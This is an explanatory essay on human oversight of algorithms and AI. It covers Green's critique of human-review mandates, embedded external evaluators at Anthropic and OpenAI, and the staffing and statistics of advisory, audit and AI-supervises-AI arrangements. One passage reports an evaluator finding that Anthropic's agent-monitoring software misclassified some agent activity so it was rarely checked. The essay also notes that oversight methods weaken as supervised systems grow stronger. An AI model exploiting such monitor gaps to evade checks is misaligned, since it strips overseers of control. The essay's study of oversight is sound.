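Many laws and policies deal with unreliable algorithms by requiring a person to review their decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people generally can't do what these rules expect of them, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that the rules can do harm. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, because a human reviewer makes it look safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

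The example of the engineer shows how this could happen. Her company could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every change, even though more than half of the errors got through.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their form of human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. An agency could get this evidence without much difficulty by planting 50 known errors among a month's cases and counting how many its reviewers catch, with and without AI help. A rule could then require a minimum score, which would be much stricter than only requiring a person to be present.

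Later experiments mostly support his first argument, though Jain and colleagues showed that people can add something when a system gives them the right cases and the right help. A human reviewer may also be useful for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain her situation to a person who can reverse the decision. But a rule that only requires a reviewer doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will have enough time and authority to reverse it.

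### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models through an external interface shortly before release. They could see how a finished model behaved but not how the company used and monitored it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

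*Embedded evaluators* work inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems, staff and documents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that made the software misclassify some of the agents' activity, so that the company was much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

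These evaluators resemble the inventors who gained a patent library. They already had the skill and motivation but lacked information, so it is unsurprising that access helped. But they can also ask follow-up questions and disagree with the company, which access alone would not do. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood Research investigators asked how the company had compiled the data it gave them, and requested a fuller set of records when the first had gaps. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

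The public sees only part of the evidence that evaluators see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. Readers mostly have to take its word for the rest, which makes evaluators' judgement and independence very important. More than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

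In November, OpenAI announced assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements give less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more access. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

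NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticized this restriction because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also noted that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

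Her objection is serious because outsiders face the same difficulty as the patients who did not know which symptoms to mention. An evaluator can request any document she has heard of, but she may only learn that a monitor was off for a week if an engineer mentions it over lunch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise but was pleased that it had voluntarily invited credible evaluators.

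Evaluators can notice, understand and judge problems, but somebody else usually has to intervene. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if companies give them little weight in their decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each company make a senior employee responsible for responding to the findings, and publish which recommendations it will follow. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board, and eventually to a government body. They also want assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months. That would take many more qualified people. Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people working for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

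### Three ways to divide the work

Overseers can divide the work with AI in several ways, which make very different demands on people.

| Arrangement | What people have to do | How many people it takes |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises and a person decides | Judge every case and know when to reject the advice | Rises with the number of cases |
| AI decides and a person audits | Examine a sample closely and stop the system if it fails | Rises slowly, if at all |
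| AI supervises AI and people set the standard | Define good work, write test cases and check the supervisor | Few, but very skilled |

If a system handles 10,000 decisions a day, an arrangement in which *AI advises and a person decides* would take 500 hours of work a day at three minutes per decision, or 63 people working eight hours each. All of them would have to stay alert through thousands of cases in which the AI is right. Most rules about human oversight are written for this arrangement, and the engineer caught 47% of errors under it. It makes most sense when decisions are few, a mistake would be hard to undo, or the person knows something the AI does not.

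If *AI decides and a person audits*, a random sample of 300 decisions might be enough. At half an hour each, ten times as long as before, they would take 19 people. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 40% of them, the chance of finding one falls to 70%, so auditors need to be good judges even though they see few cases. They also need the authority to stop the system. Auditing does little to prevent rare disasters. If one of the 10,000 decisions is catastrophic, there is a 3% chance that it is in the sample, and the AI will already have carried it out by the time the auditors see it.

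Auditors can find more errors per hour by concentrating on cases where the AI is unsure, as Jain and colleagues did. But they would then miss the mistakes it makes confidently, so they should still choose some cases at random.

When *AI supervises AI and people set the standard*, people rarely look at individual cases. They decide what counts as good work, write it down clearly enough for an AI to apply, and test the supervising AI on cases whose answers they know. The evidence that weaker models can supervise stronger ones this way is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, watching a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites tests of several oversight methods in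 which every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger relative to its supervisor.

People would also have to keep updating the standard. Jain and colleagues expect human values to continue to change, and doubt that an AI could work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. For example, someone who sets standards for a billing system has to decide whether charging a customer twice and refunding her the next day counts as an error.

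Testing a supervising AI also requires a source of correct answers. Jain and colleagues could measure their checker's accuracy only because careful human raters had already determined which sentences were true. A company that hands every ordinary case to AI may eventually have no raters skilled enough to make those judgments.
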